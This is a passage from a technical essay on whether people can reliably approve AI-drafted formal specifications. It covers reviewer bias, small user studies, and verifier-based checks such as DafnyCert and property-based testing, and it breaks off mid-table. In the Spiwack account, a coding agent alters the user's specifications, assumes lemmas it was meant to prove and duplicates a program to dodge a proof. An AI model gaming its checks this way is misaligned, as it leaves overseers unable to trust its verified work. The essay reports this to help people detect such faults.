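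People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015 work summarised by Beck and colleagues, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than humans overall, a tendency called algorithm aversion. A reviewer who has caught an absurd postcondition might then rewrite correct ones, which does the most harm when few drafts are wrong. In the emissions experiment, three wrong suggestions in a row produced at most a slight rise in false alarms, but participants who hadn't noticed the errors had no reason to become more suspicious.

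### From figures and tissue to specifications

None of the experiments on emissions figures, tissue images or clinical drafts involved formal specifications, so applying their results to specification reviewers is an inference. Kaufman and Murali used model-written specifications, but their experiment couldn't isolate the model's effect.

The effect of extra work probably carries over best to reviewing specifications, and it may well be larger there. Typing a number from a table takes seconds, whereas writing a missing clause in Lean can take an hour, and accepting a draft takes one click in either case. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that whoever judges a suggestion doesn't have to correct it. Attitudes could matter too, because people who volunteer to approve a model's drafts are likely to think well of models. Beck and colleagues raise a similar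 worry about AI researchers who check the output of automated systems.

The detection rates in the emissions experiment can't be applied directly to specification review, but their order suggests which errors reviewers are more likely to miss. Participants did well when they could compare the suggestion with a cell in the table, and badly when they had to work out what a definition implied. Checking a stated input limit is like comparing the suggestion with a cell, while finding a missing clause takes the kind of reasoning that participants struggled with.

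Anchoring can help a pathologist who moves 44% of the way toward the AI's estimate, because the average of two estimates is often better than either. A specification reviewer is exposed to the harm from anchoring without this benefit, because there is no midpoint between drop-all and keep-one. If the reviewer adds the client's drop-all clause to the draft above but keeps the clause that requires every input number to appear, no program can satisfy the resulting specification on a list with repeats.

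A draft may also influence its reviewer more than the AI's estimates influenced the pathologists. The pathologists knew their task well and had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, which still carried slightly more weight than the AI's. A reviewer who opens the draft straight away has no earlier judgement to compare it with. If the requirement is a vague sentence in an email, the draft may be the only precise interpretation of it that the reviewer has seen. A client who wrote that sentence also risks what Ziadeh and Knoche call customisation bias, in which people trust an output too much because they believe it reflects their own input. A specification drafted from the client's words may feel like the client's own work.

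Professional experience protects reviewers less when no single person has all of it. A pathologist knows both what tumour cells look like and what the percentage means. With a specification, that knowledge is often split between a client who understands the request and an engineer who understands the formula. The client then relies on the model to explain the formula, and the engineer relies on it to interpret the request.

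The findings on time pressure and pay are the least applicable to specification review. A ten-second countdown is very different from having a queue of forty drafts to review, and people's response to a 75-pence bonus is no guide to what they do when their name is on the approval. It seems reasonable to expect hurried reviewers to rely more on the draft, but not to estimate how much more from these findings.

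Late feedback could lead reviewers to trust a model too much or too little. Compile errors and failed proofs show up quickly, but a missing clause may go unnoticed until a customer reports the fault months later, and even then no one may trace it back to the specification. Reviewers' trust will then depend mostly on how often they see compile errors and failed proofs. When a new model stops making syntax errors, reviewers will probably trust it more, even if it omits just as many clauses as the old one.

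## Experiments that compare writing with correcting a draft

Testing whether approval matches authorship requires giving both tasks to comparable people and counting the wrong specifications that remain after each. Published studies come close to this test. People made about half as many errors reading temporal logic as writing it, but they weren't checking drafts for faults. In a few studies, students wrote specifications with and without a language model, and other studies collected ratings. The direct comparisons between correcting a draft and writing from scratch come from survey research, translation and linguistics.

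### Students writing specifications with and without a model

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, tested an editor extension that uses a model to write the specification and proof hints for a Dafny program. Seven master's students with six weeks of Dafny experience each had to supply the preconditions, postconditions and whatever else the verifier needed for six short programs, such as one that finds the smallest number in an array. In a crossover design, four students did three of the tasks with the extension and three by hand, and the other three students did the reverse. Students succeeded on 85.7% of tasks with the extension, taking 6.2 minutes on average, and on 42.1% by hand, taking 11.1 minutes.

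The design gives 21 tasks with each method, and 85.7% is 18 of 21. The manual rate of 42.1% is 8 of 19 and doesn't match any whole number out of 21, so it probably leaves out two tasks. Students had up to 15 minutes per task but only an hour in total, so some may have run out of time. Counting both missing tasks as failures would lower the manual rate to 38%. The gap is large either way, but the data come from only seven people.

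Success meant that Dafny verified the program along with test assertions supplied by the researchers. Dafny checks those assertions against the specification, not the code, so they often fail when a postcondition is too weak. The extension runs the same check, retries if the check fails, and puts a version that passes into the editor. A student could therefore succeed without reading the specification. The study measures how fast students get a program through the verifier, and it can't show whether they would notice a faulty draft that passed.

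Drafts like that do occur. Faria and colleagues also compared model-written specifications for 110 programs with expert solutions and judged 106 of them equivalent. Three of the others left out a limit on the inputs, and one was too strict. The task was to return any position where a value occurs in an array, but the draft required the first. The proof succeeded because the code happened to return the first position, and the supplied test passed because it allowed either of two positions. This draft would have counted as a success in the student study.

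In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), Carreira, Silva and colleagues gave fourteen master's students two Dafny problems each, with up to 30 minutes per problem. Each student could use ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1) on one of the problems, chosen at random. The researchers graded the work by hand from 0 to 20, and the students averaged 17.39 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. The paper's text gives the gain as 5.04 points, but the averages differ by 8.03, which is also the midpoint of the reported confidence interval.

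In the first half of each problem, students received a finished specification and wrote the code. In the second, they received a description in English and wrote both the specification and the code. ChatGPT raised the average score from 9.90 to 19.52 on the first half and from 8.82 to 15.26 on the second. In the second half, students using ChatGPT scored about three points lower on the specification than on the code, after the researchers removed one outlier. So ChatGPT helped least with writing the specification, which is the task a model would take over if people only approved its drafts.

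Six of the 14 students only prompted ChatGPT and never edited its output, which is close to accepting a draft as it stands. One of the six scored in the top five, two in the middle four and three in the bottom five. These numbers are very small, and stronger students may have needed the model less. Another student received a correct solution, didn't recognise it and told the model to change it, which in an approval step would have spoiled a correct draft.

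In a third study, *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025), students did worse with a model. Sixteen undergraduates over two years specified one system unaided and later another with ChatGPT, and two instructors graded both. They used the B-Method, in which a specification describes a system's possible states and the operations that change them. The average grade fell from 77.9% to 59.8% in 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-3.5, and from 73.3% to 70.9% in 2024, with GPT-4.

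Old models probably explain much of that, but the study's design might too. The researchers did not assign students at random, and all the students worked unaided before using ChatGPT. The unaided exercise counted for 30% of the course mark, while the paper doesn't mention any marks for the exercise with ChatGPT. The researchers also told students to put correctness first but otherwise reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as they could. Students who relied on it least produced better specifications, though more able students may have needed it less.

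All three studies compare students working alone with students who have access to a model and may freely write, prompt, copy or edit, so the second group mixes authorship with approval. The results suggest that beginners short of time do better with help from a recent model than with no help, but they do not show how an expert who writes a specification compares with an expert who reviews a draft.

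### Ratings of finished drafts

To evaluate *SpecSyn*, a tool that drafts specifications for C programs, 17 graduate students who had studied the notation scored 70 specifications from 1 to 5. These covered 14 functions, each with four tool-written versions and one reference version, and the students didn't know which was which. For how well a specification captured the function's purpose, SpecSyn averaged 4.07, the references 3.95 and an older tool, SpecGen, 3.92. For how much it helped the students understand the program, SpecSyn averaged 3.78, the references 3.99 and SpecGen 4.05. None of these differences was statistically significant.

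Rating a specification favourably is a form of approval, because the rater has to judge whether it seems to describe what the program should do. The reliability of that judgement is what is in doubt. If raters overlook a missing clause, they give the specification a high score, which then looks like evidence that nothing was missing.

The tool's test results give some evidence that something like this happened. Across the whole benchmark, SpecSyn's output covered between 61% and 76% of the statements in the reference specifications, depending on the model, and SpecGen's covered 45% to 60%. Raters nevertheless scored both as highly as the references. They did mark down very thin specifications, giving an average of 1.62 to a tool that covered 16% to 22% of the reference statements. So they could recognize an almost empty specification, but perhaps not a substantial one that was incomplete.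 The evidence is inconclusive because the team chose functions for which every tool had produced something, and coverage on those may have been better than average.

The person who knows what was intended is a better judge than an outsider. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared requirements they had written in ordinary language with a model's revisions, for a total of 130 pairs. They rated the revisions higher on several qualities, including readability and lack of ambiguity. In 43% of the comparisons, they said the revision correctly included something they hadn't mentioned. This is a point in favour of drafts, since most of authors' failures are omissions. It also shows how anchoring could affect a client, who may read a sensible addition and conclude that they had meant it all along. Ratings can't distinguish this from an addition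 the client really had intended.

### Stating the requirement before the model starts

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) varied how much people had to state for themselves. The 72 participants, who had all taken courses in requirements engineering, each used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to write a Python function that either suggested free meeting times or decided whether a set of resource requests could be met. The task descriptions left much unspecified, such as what counts as "typical working hours". The researchers randomly assigned people to groups balanced for Python skill and experience with models, and ran each finished program on 33 hidden tests.

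| What participants had to write first | Average tests failed, of 33 | Their own estimate of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.54 | 23 points too high |
| A short template: goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints, assumptions | 19.67 | 6 points too high |
| A fuller template, with invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules | 11.38 | 22 points too low |

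The short template cut failures by 8.7% and the fuller one by 47.2%, though the second figure calls for caution. A plain comparison of the three groups shows a highly significant difference, but the fuller template's advantage was not significant in a model that adjusts for the task, after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). The hidden tests also target the kinds of rule that the fuller template asks about, which favors that group. Even in that group, only one program out of 24 passed every test.

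Participants wrote these requirements themselves in ordinary language, and no one reviewed a draft specification. The experiment is still relevant to approval, because those who wrote no requirements had to assess afterwards how the model had interpreted a vague request, and they judged it far too favorably. Those who filled in the fuller template got better programs and trusted them less.

The reason the fuller template helped is less clear. The model may have needed the extra content, or the participants may have needed the thinking that went into it. Onagh and Nayebi credit the whole activity of specifying, including planning and reflection. If the gain came from the content, a person could approve a template drafted by a model with little loss, but if it came from the thinking, approval would lose most of the gain. A fourth group that corrected a template filled in by a model would have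 separated the two explanations and taken little effort to add.

People can get a specification wrong even when they write it themselves and delegate everything else, as one engineer's account illustrates. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes building a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. He wrote the specifications in Rocq and left nearly all the code and every proof to a coding agent. The solver's own specification was simple, but the proof also needed an invariant (a condition that stays true throughout the run), which took about 50 lines. Although Spiwack has a doctorate in the field, he left parts out.

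He found out because the proofs failed, often after a long wait, and the agent then offered counterexamples that he found good. But a gap in an invariant tends to be discovered because the proof of the top-level specification depends on that invariant, whereas a gap in the top-level specification makes the proof easier. His experience is therefore stronger evidence that authors can mend supporting conditions than that they can get the main statement right.

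Spiwack also ended up reviewing the agent's work. The agent altered his specifications, assumed lemmas (supporting statements) that it was supposed to prove, and once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a rewritten version was correct. He warns that such changes are easy to miss among thousands of lines of new proof. He advises keeping the important statements separate, so that any change to them stands out, though he admits he didn't do this himself. He judged the process much faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but no faster than writing the program alone. This is one person's report on one project, with no version written by hand for comparison.

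### Survey codes, translations and word labels

Survey researchers have worried for decades about letting checkers see the result they are checking. Survey offices turn free-text answers into codes, such as an occupation number for "I drive a lorry", and a second coder checks the result. In dependent verification, the second coder sees the first code and decides whether it is right, as a person does when approving a drafted specification. In independent verification, the second coder assigns a code without seeing the first, and someone then resolves any differences.

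Lyberg and Eckman report that, in experiments, checkers who see the first code miss at least half of the errors. The Python programmers similarly failed to recognise 51% of incorrect postconditions, but the tasks are so different that the similarity may be chance.

In the same experiments, field workers who corrected a list of an area's housing units on the spot added 81% of the units it lacked. They did much better than the coders, plausibly because they could see the missing houses in the street. A clause missing from a specification, however, may not be written down anywhere.

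Lyberg and Eckman note that independent verification costs more, is harder to administer and has errors of its own. For specifications, a second person would write one from scratch and somebody would compare it with the draft, so a team would pay for both authorship and approval.

In other fields, correcting a draft has clearly worked better than starting from scratch. The linguists who built the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with a grammatical label on every word, compared labelling by hand with correcting the output of an automatic tagger. In *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) report that labelling by hand took about twice as long, produced an error rate about 50% higher, and led to about twice as much disagreement between annotators. Fort and Sagot (2010) repeated the comparison on text from the same collection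 in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*. They confirmed the gain in quality but also found that the automatic labels biased the annotators.

An experiment on translation had a similar result. In Green, Heer and Manning's *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013), translators worked from English into Arabic, French or German, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a machine translation. Editing took less time and, to the researchers' surprise, produced better translations. Machine translation was much worse in 2013 than it is now.

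These results show that correcting a draft is not always worse than writing from scratch. People who write from scratch get tired and make mistakes, many of which a decent draft prevents. If a tagger is wrong on a few words in a hundred, an annotator can overlook a good share of its errors and still produce more accurate work than a colleague who tags by hand.

The type of fault probably determines whether specifications are more like word labels or survey codes. An annotator can check word labels in order without looking for omissions, because every word in a sentence has exactly one label on the page. A translator can drop a phrase, but the complete source sentence is there to compare with the translation. Approval may well beat authorship on stated input limits, which a reviewer can also check one by one. For missing clauses and misread requests, there is no complete original to compare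 with, so the survey results seem the better guide, although even the survey coders had the respondent's answer in front of them.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people either to write formal specifications or to approve drafts that contain known faults. Carreira and colleagues came closest to such random assignment by randomly choosing which problem each student solved with help, but they planted no faults and didn't separate accepting a draft from writing one with assistance. Kaufman and Murali used postconditions known to be wrong, but none of their participants wrote postconditions.

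A decisive experiment would need at least three groups of people who can write in the notation. The first would write each specification from the requirement, the second would approve or correct a draft, and the third would write down the expected results for a few inputs before opening the same draft. The third group would show how much of any damage comes from seeing the draft too early.

The researchers would first have to establish what each client means. For "remove duplicates", the client would give the right output for `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, the empty list and a few awkward cases before anyone writes a specification. Participants would see only the request. The researchers would then score the specifications against the client's answers and a set of wrong outputs, to catch those that are too strict or too weak. An expert who doesn't know which group a specification came from would read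 the rest.

About one draft in ten should be wrong, since most drafts are correct in practice. The faults should come from real model output and include missing clauses, one-way implications and misread requests. They should be faults that neither the compiler nor a failed proof would reveal, so that finding them depends on the reader. Participants shouldn't know how many faults there are, or that the experiment tests whether they find them. The volunteers in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), which compared debugging with and without AI, knew only that the study concerned program verification. The results should include the share of final specifications that are wrong, the time taken, and the number of correct drafts into which reviewers introduced errors. The experimenters could tell half of the approvers that a colleague wrote the drafts, to separate the effect of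 trust in machines from the effect of having a draft at all.

Such an experiment would have to be big. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly this many specifications:

```
n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

If authors get 10% wrong and approvers 15%, the experiment requires about 680 specifications per group. At ten specifications each, that is 68 people per group, and in practice more, because one person's specifications tend to be similar in quality. If approvers get 20% wrong, about 200 specifications per group are enough. Even with 680 approvals, the estimate of the detection rate would be fairly rough. If one draft in ten is wrong, only 68 of the 680 are faulty, which is enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about 12 percentage points.

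Random assignment also excludes the people for whom approval is most attractive, because clients who don't know how to write Dafny can't be assigned to the writing group. For them, the fair comparison is between approving a model's draft and having an engineer write the specification after talking to them. An experiment on that would have to count the engineer's misunderstandings as well as the client's oversights.

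## Machine checks to run before a person approves

A machine can't check a draft against what the client meant, but it can detect many drafts that are too weak, a fault reviewers easily miss. Once a draft compiles, the approver should test it on examples, then look for a different program that satisfies it, then try large numbers of altered outputs. All of these checks can be run before anyone reads the formula.

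### Testing the specification on examples

Suppose the client wants to remove every number that appears more than once, and gives an example in which `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` should become `[1, 3, 4]`. A faithful specification accepts that output and rejects an altered one, such as `[1, 3]`. The condition `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)` accepts both, so it is too weak. This test requires only the specification and the example, not a program.

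In Python, a computer can evaluate the condition directly. Dafny specifications often contain statements about every integer, or about the existence of some value, which a computer can't always evaluate. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) uses the Dafny verifier instead. His tool keeps the draft's postcondition but replaces the program with a few lines that set the inputs and assign the expected output. If Dafny can prove the postcondition, the specification accepts that input-output pair.

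The tool then alters the output in up to five ways, such as adding a small number to an integer or dropping an element from a list, and runs Dafny again on each version. The share of altered outputs that the specification rejects is its completeness score:

```
completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried
```

The postcondition `true` accepts everything, so it scores 0.

Lahiri's main example is a function that finds the elements two arrays share. GPT-4 had written a specification with two clauses, one of which forbids repeats in the result. The other is:

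```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

In words, every number in the result is in both arrays. The people who built the dataset had read this specification and labelled it strong. For the arrays `[3, 4, 5, 6]` and `[5, 7, 4, 10]`, Dafny proved that the specification accepts the expected result, `[4, 5]`, but also that it accepts `[4]` alone and `[5]` alone. The clause limits what the result may contain without requiring it to contain anything, so even an empty result satisfies it, as Lahiri points out in his 2026 article.

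The repair is to change `==>` ("implies") to `<==>` ("if and only if"):

```
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

Now any number that is in both arrays must also be in the result.

| Result | Right answer? | Specification with `==>` | Specification with `<==>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[4, 5]` | yes | accepts | accepts |
| `[5, 4]` | yes | accepts | accepts |
| `[4]` | no | accepts | rejects |
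| `[]` | no | accepts | rejects |
| `[6]` | no | rejects | rejects |

The original specification scored 0.6. With a few exceptions, specifications labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. A benchmark needs a score like this, but an approver learns more from seeing which altered outputs the specification accepts, because an accepted output such as `[4]` shows what the specification is missing.

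In the 2026 article, Lahiri summarises the results as three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones caused by copying errors. The human labellers had missed all five. The three mislabelled specifications were too weak. One was for the shared-elements function. Another was for a function that should find the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but the specification only required the result to be at least that large. The third was for a function that removes one array's elements from another, and it again used `==>` instead of `<==>`.

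The inconsistent cases are less clear. The 2024 paper lists three instead of two, and the errors it describes were in the tests, not the specifications. For example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, and a correct specification rejected it. So when a specification rejects an expected output, the approver should recheck the test before changing the specification.

The same dataset contained a specification for removing duplicates. The task was to drop every element that appears more than once, but GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each, so it failed on the examples. Of the checks an approver can run at this stage, only the examples can catch that error, because only they contain information about what the client wanted.

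The method is limited in practice because proofs about concrete values can be surprisingly hard. To show that 97 is prime, a verifier has to check every possible divisor up to 96, and Dafny won't always do so unprompted. Lahiri had checked only 64 of the 153 specifications when he published, partly for this reason and partly because the tool couldn't read some of the files. He also counts an altered output as rejected whenever Dafny can't prove that the specification accepts it. That is reasonable, since Dafny has just proved that the specification accepts a nearly identical output, but some weak specifications could still get a perfect score, and COINS has a similar gap.

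In a stricter test, the verifier must prove that the specification allows only the expected output. For a sorting function and the input `[3, 1, 2]`, it must prove from the specification alone that the result is `[1, 2, 3]`. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, had AI agents write such tests for AutoCLRS, a collection of textbook algorithms that agents had already specified, coded and proved correct. The tests exposed gaps in the specifications of 8 of the 52 algorithms.

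One gap was in the specification of a hash table, which stores items in a fixed number of slots. The specification allowed `insert` to report failure every time, even when the table had space. Another was in Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its postcondition fixed the sizes of some arrays and a few boundary values, but didn't require the links to connect anything. On a triangle whose sides have weights 1, 2 and 3, the agents could not prove that the algorithm picks the sides with weights 1 and 2. The verifier had accepted both algorithms before anyone ran these tests. Swamy and Lahiri caution against concluding that the other 44 specifications are precise, since a small example may not test the missing part.

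### Searching for a different program

Examples test a specification on a few inputs. A broader check is to look for two programs that behave differently but both satisfy the specification. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand when they disabled IronFleet's check for repeated requests and found that the proof still succeeded. Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert, which automates the search and produces evidence that anyone with Dafny can recheck.

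Their definitions start from the set of outputs that a specification allows for a given input. If P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, then for any input x that satisfies P, the set is:

```
A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }
```

A specification is *strong* if this set has exactly one member for every permitted input, and *weak* if it has more than one member for some permitted input. It is *infeasible* if the set is empty for some permitted input, and *vacuous* if the precondition permits no inputs. The specifications for removing duplicates include one of each.

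| Specification | Outputs it allows | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| the drop-all line | one for every list | strong |
| the keep-one line | one for every list | strong |
| `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)` | for `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`: `[1, 3, 4]`, `[1, 3]`, `[]` and others | weak |
| the drop-all line plus `len(result) < len(numbers)` | none for `[5, 6, 7]` | infeasible |
| any postcondition with the precondition `False` | no list is permitted | vacuous |

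To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a short test program that calls the function twice on the same input and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal:

```
first  := f(x)
second := f(x)
prove first == second
```

The function is the same both times, but Dafny checks each call using only the function's specification, not its code. From the specification, Dafny can use only the fact that `first` and `second` both satisfy the postcondition, so it can prove them equal only if the postcondition allows a single output. The function's verified code shows that at least one output exists.

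If that proof fails, the specification may still be strong. For one function that adds neighbouring numbers in a list, Dafny could show that the two results matched at every position, but it needed a few lines of hints to prove that the lists were equal. When a proof fails, DafnyCert therefore looks for evidence that the specification is weak.

1. It makes many small changes to the program, such as adding 1 to an expression or swapping two elements of a list. It also tries replacing the entire program with one that returns default values.
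2. Dafny checks each changed program against the original specification, and the tool keeps the ones that pass.
3. The tool runs those programs and the original on up to 200 random inputs that satisfy the precondition, and looks for one on which they disagree.

This is mutation testing, which programmers normally use to check whether a test suite detects errors deliberately added to the code. Here the specification takes the place of the test suite. The last step is necessary because some changes don't affect what a program does, so a changed program that satisfies the specification is evidence of weakness only if its output differs from the original's on some input. The changed program and that input together form a *certificate of weakness*.

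In one case, a function receives the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take, and has to return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top. The entire postcondition was:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

DafnyCert replaced the program with the single line `result := 0`, and Dafny verified it. The tool then ran both programs on a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The climber needs a new rung at every height from 1 to 462, so the original program returned 462, while the replacement returned 0. Both programs satisfy the specification, which the benchmark had labelled strong.

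A certificate like this is easier to judge than a formula. A reviewer who can't read Dafny can still see that 0 is the wrong answer for that ladder.

Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 functions from two benchmarks, and it produced a certificate of strength or weakness for 91.3% of them. It took under a minute of computer time per function on average. An AI agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote certificates for nearly all of the rest, at an average cost of 27 cents. Dafny and a separate checking program reject any certificate that doesn't hold, so nobody has to trust the agent. A team can safely let the model that drafted a specification search for its weaknesses, provided they don't treat a failed search as a pass.

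The simplest change, replacing the whole program with default values, was also the most productive. In a sample where the full search found certificates for 404 weak specifications, this change alone was enough for 73% of them. An approver can try it on a new draft without a special tool, by using the verifier to check whether a program that returns 0, `false` or an empty list satisfies the specification.

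The 218 human labels came from one of the two benchmarks, which is from the same project as the specifications Lahiri tested. The certificates contradicted 20 of the labels, and in 19 of those cases a weak specification had been labelled strong. By the certificates, 51 of the 218 specifications were weak, so the labellers had recognised 32 of the weak ones, or 63%, which is close to the detection rates of about 60% in the expert audits of Verus and Lean specifications. The labellers may have done somewhat better than 63%, because they were judging whether each specification fitted its task. Some tasks have several right answers, and a specification that allows all of them is faithful but counts as weak here.

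Labels produced with a language model were much less reliable. In the other benchmark, a specification is labelled "strong" if a model translated it directly from the task description, whether or not anyone checked the result. In files with a single function, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were actually weak.

Sometimes the search finds no certificate of either kind. It can miss a weakness because random inputs rarely satisfy a complicated precondition, and it can fail to prove strength because the proof needs an inductive argument that Dafny doesn't find by itself. The approver should treat these drafts as undecided, even if a changed program passes. On the 324 functions where DafnyCert had no other evidence, calling a specification weak if any changed program passed did barely better than chance, because most of the strong specifications also had changed programs that passed,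 all of them harmless.

DafnyCert also needs a verified program to start from, while an approver usually sees the specification before the code exists. The double-call proof and the default-value program need only the specification, so a team can try them right away. For the full search, a model can write a throwaway program first. The benchmark functions are small and self-contained, and Silva and colleagues expect larger industrial code to be harder. Goldweber and colleagues, however, found faults in six real systems with methods that they, too, adapted from software testing, though some are manual.

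### Trying altered outputs at random

Both Lahiri's method and DafnyCert depend on a verifier that finds proofs automatically, so the same checks take more resources in Lean. Feng and Sergey's blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) reports that a budget that would cover dozens of small proved tests in Dafny covered only three or four in Lean. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), which describes a system that drafts Lean specifications and then writes code for them, reports the same problem.

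Their alternative is property-based testing, in which a program generates many random values, checks whether a stated property holds for each one, and reports any value for which it fails. Programmers normally use it on code. To use it on a specification, Feng and Sergey start from an input i and its intended output o, and check three properties:

- *admissibility*: the precondition permits i;
- *soundness*: the postcondition accepts o;
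- *uniqueness*: the postcondition rejects every output other than o.

The check doesn't require a proof of uniqueness, because a single wrong output that the postcondition accepts is enough to refute it. Such an output is hard to find with random values, since most are so far from the right answer that even a weak specification rejects them. The tool therefore makes small changes to the right answer, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list.

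Changing one character of the right answer exposed a fault in the specification for a function that converts a number to binary and puts "db" at each end, so that 32 becomes `db100000db`. For the input 0, the specification accepted `db/db` as well as the correct `db0db`. It turned each character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The code for "/" is one lower, which should give −1, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so the slash counted as a 0. Random strings would be very unlikely to reveal this fault, because they almost never begin and end with "db".

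Another specification was for a program that returns the last position of a value in a sorted array, or −1 if the value is absent. One clause covered results of 0 or more, and another covered −1. Neither covered −2, so the specification accepted −2 for any input. For an empty array and the value 0, it also accepted position 0, because Lean returns a default value of 0 when a program looks beyond the end of an array. A reader could check both clauses, find them correct, and never consider −2. Feng and Sergey recommend limiting the range of every output variable, which here means requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the array's length.

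These faults came from two published benchmarks, Verina and CLEVER, whose specifications Feng and Sergey describe as human-written and already vetted. The tests found that 13 of 188 specifications in Verina and 18 of 104 in CLEVER were too weak, or about 10.6% overall. The benchmark teams acknowledged the faults, and nearly all of those in Verina had been corrected by the time of the post.

That 10.6% is the closest available estimate of an error rate for human authors. It counts only the weak specifications that testing found, so the true fault rate in these benchmarks is probably higher. Engineers who write specifications at work may make more or fewer errors than researchers who build benchmarks.

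Authors can run the same checks on their own specifications. If the checks remove the same share of faults from authored and drafted specifications, both error rates fall but their ratio stays the same, so the detection rate a reviewer needs to match an author, 1 − a/m, doesn't change.

Unlike proof, property-based testing works only if a computer can evaluate the postcondition on specific values. If a clause requires some number to exist and sets no limit on its size, trying numbers one at a time can't refute the clause. In program specifications, though, the number is usually something like a position in a list, so the tool can work out the limits and try every value.

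### Wrong specifications that pass

The keep-one line allows exactly one output for every list. DafnyCert would certify it as strong, and it would pass the uniqueness test on examples that fit keep-one, even though the client wants drop-all. Silva and colleagues found one specification like this among the 218 with human labels. The only behaviour it allowed was not the one the task described, so the labellers were right to mark it down.

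Only an example with the right answer reveals this kind of error. GPT-4's keep-one specification failed Lahiri's check because the benchmark supplied the expected outputs. If GPT-4 had also written the tests, it would very likely have expected `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and the specification would have passed. Swamy and Lahiri recommend having separate agents write the specification and the tests, and hiding the tests from the agents working on the specification. They mainly worry that an agent might tailor a specification to its tests, though they haven't yet seen this happen. Using separate agents gives less protection when both misread the task in the same way. These studies didn't measure how often that happens, but Wang and colleagues' audit of Lean drafts found nine errors that had passed model-written tests.

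A person should therefore supply at least some of the expected outputs, or confirm them one by one. Even a client who can't read a specification can write down the correct output for `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`. The two readings must give different outputs for the chosen example, because an example like `[5, 6, 7]` would pass under both.

A wrong precondition, such as one that permits only lists without repeats, can also hide an error from these checks, because they all ignore the inputs it excludes. The admissibility test catches this precondition when the client's example contains a repeat. Feng and Sergey treat a failure of that test as a sign that the example is unsuitable, but it may be the most important result for an approver, because it means the draft excludes an input the client asked about. The opposite error, a missing limit on the inputs, will usually go unnoticed unless the client also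 supplies an input that the function should reject.

### Right specifications that fail

Many requirements allow more than one correct output. A client who asks for the elements two arrays share may accept either `[4, 5]` or `[5, 4]`. The repaired specification accepts both, so it is weak by DafnyCert's definition and fails the uniqueness test. Feng and Sergey give the example of partitioning, a step in the quicksort algorithm that moves small items to one side of a list and large items to the other, in any order within each side.

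When a uniqueness check fails, the client therefore needs to decide whether both outputs are acceptable. The danger is that a model treats the failure as a fault and changes the specification to remove it. For the shared elements, it could add a clause requiring ascending order, and the specification would then pass but be too strict. For example, one draft in the study by Faria and colleagues required a value's first position, so it would pass a uniqueness check that a faithful specification would fail.

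Lahiri's score partly avoids the problem because it measures the share of altered outputs that a specification rejects, so the specification doesn't have to reject them all. Feng and Sergey suggest a more exact solution, which they haven't yet built. The user would define when two outputs count as equivalent, and the check would look for two accepted outputs that aren't equivalent. For the shared elements, two lists would be equivalent if they contain the same numbers in any order, so the check would no longer flag `[5, 4]` but would still flag `[4]`. But the definition of equivalence is itself a small specification, so if a model writes it, somebody has to confirm that the client doesn't care about order.

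## Questions that let a reviewer judge a specification

Machine checks can reveal that a draft accepts `[4]` when two arrays share both 4 and 5, but a person still has to decide whether `[4]` is acceptable. Most clients can do that without reading any Dafny. A team can build much of a review from similar questions, each about a single output, a phrase in the request or an English description of the formula. None of these questions catches every kind of fault, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

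### Asking about one output at a time

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a Microsoft research system that uses questions about outputs to work out which of several programs a person wants.

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an output.
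3. The system runs every test on every program.
4. It picks the test that best separates the programs and asks the user whether the output is right, wrong or undefined. "Undefined" means that the function should never receive that input, such as −4 for a square root.
5. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer and asks about another test.

To find the best test, the system counts how many programs pass it and how many fail:

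```
score = smaller group / larger group
```

A score of 1 means the test splits the programs evenly, so answering either "right" or "wrong" eliminates half of them. If every program passes, the score is 0 and the answer would eliminate nothing.

Suppose a client asks for a function that removes duplicates, and a model writes four programs. They give these outputs on three inputs:

| Program | `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` | `[4, 1, 1, 3]` | `[5, 6, 7]` |
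|---|---|---|---|
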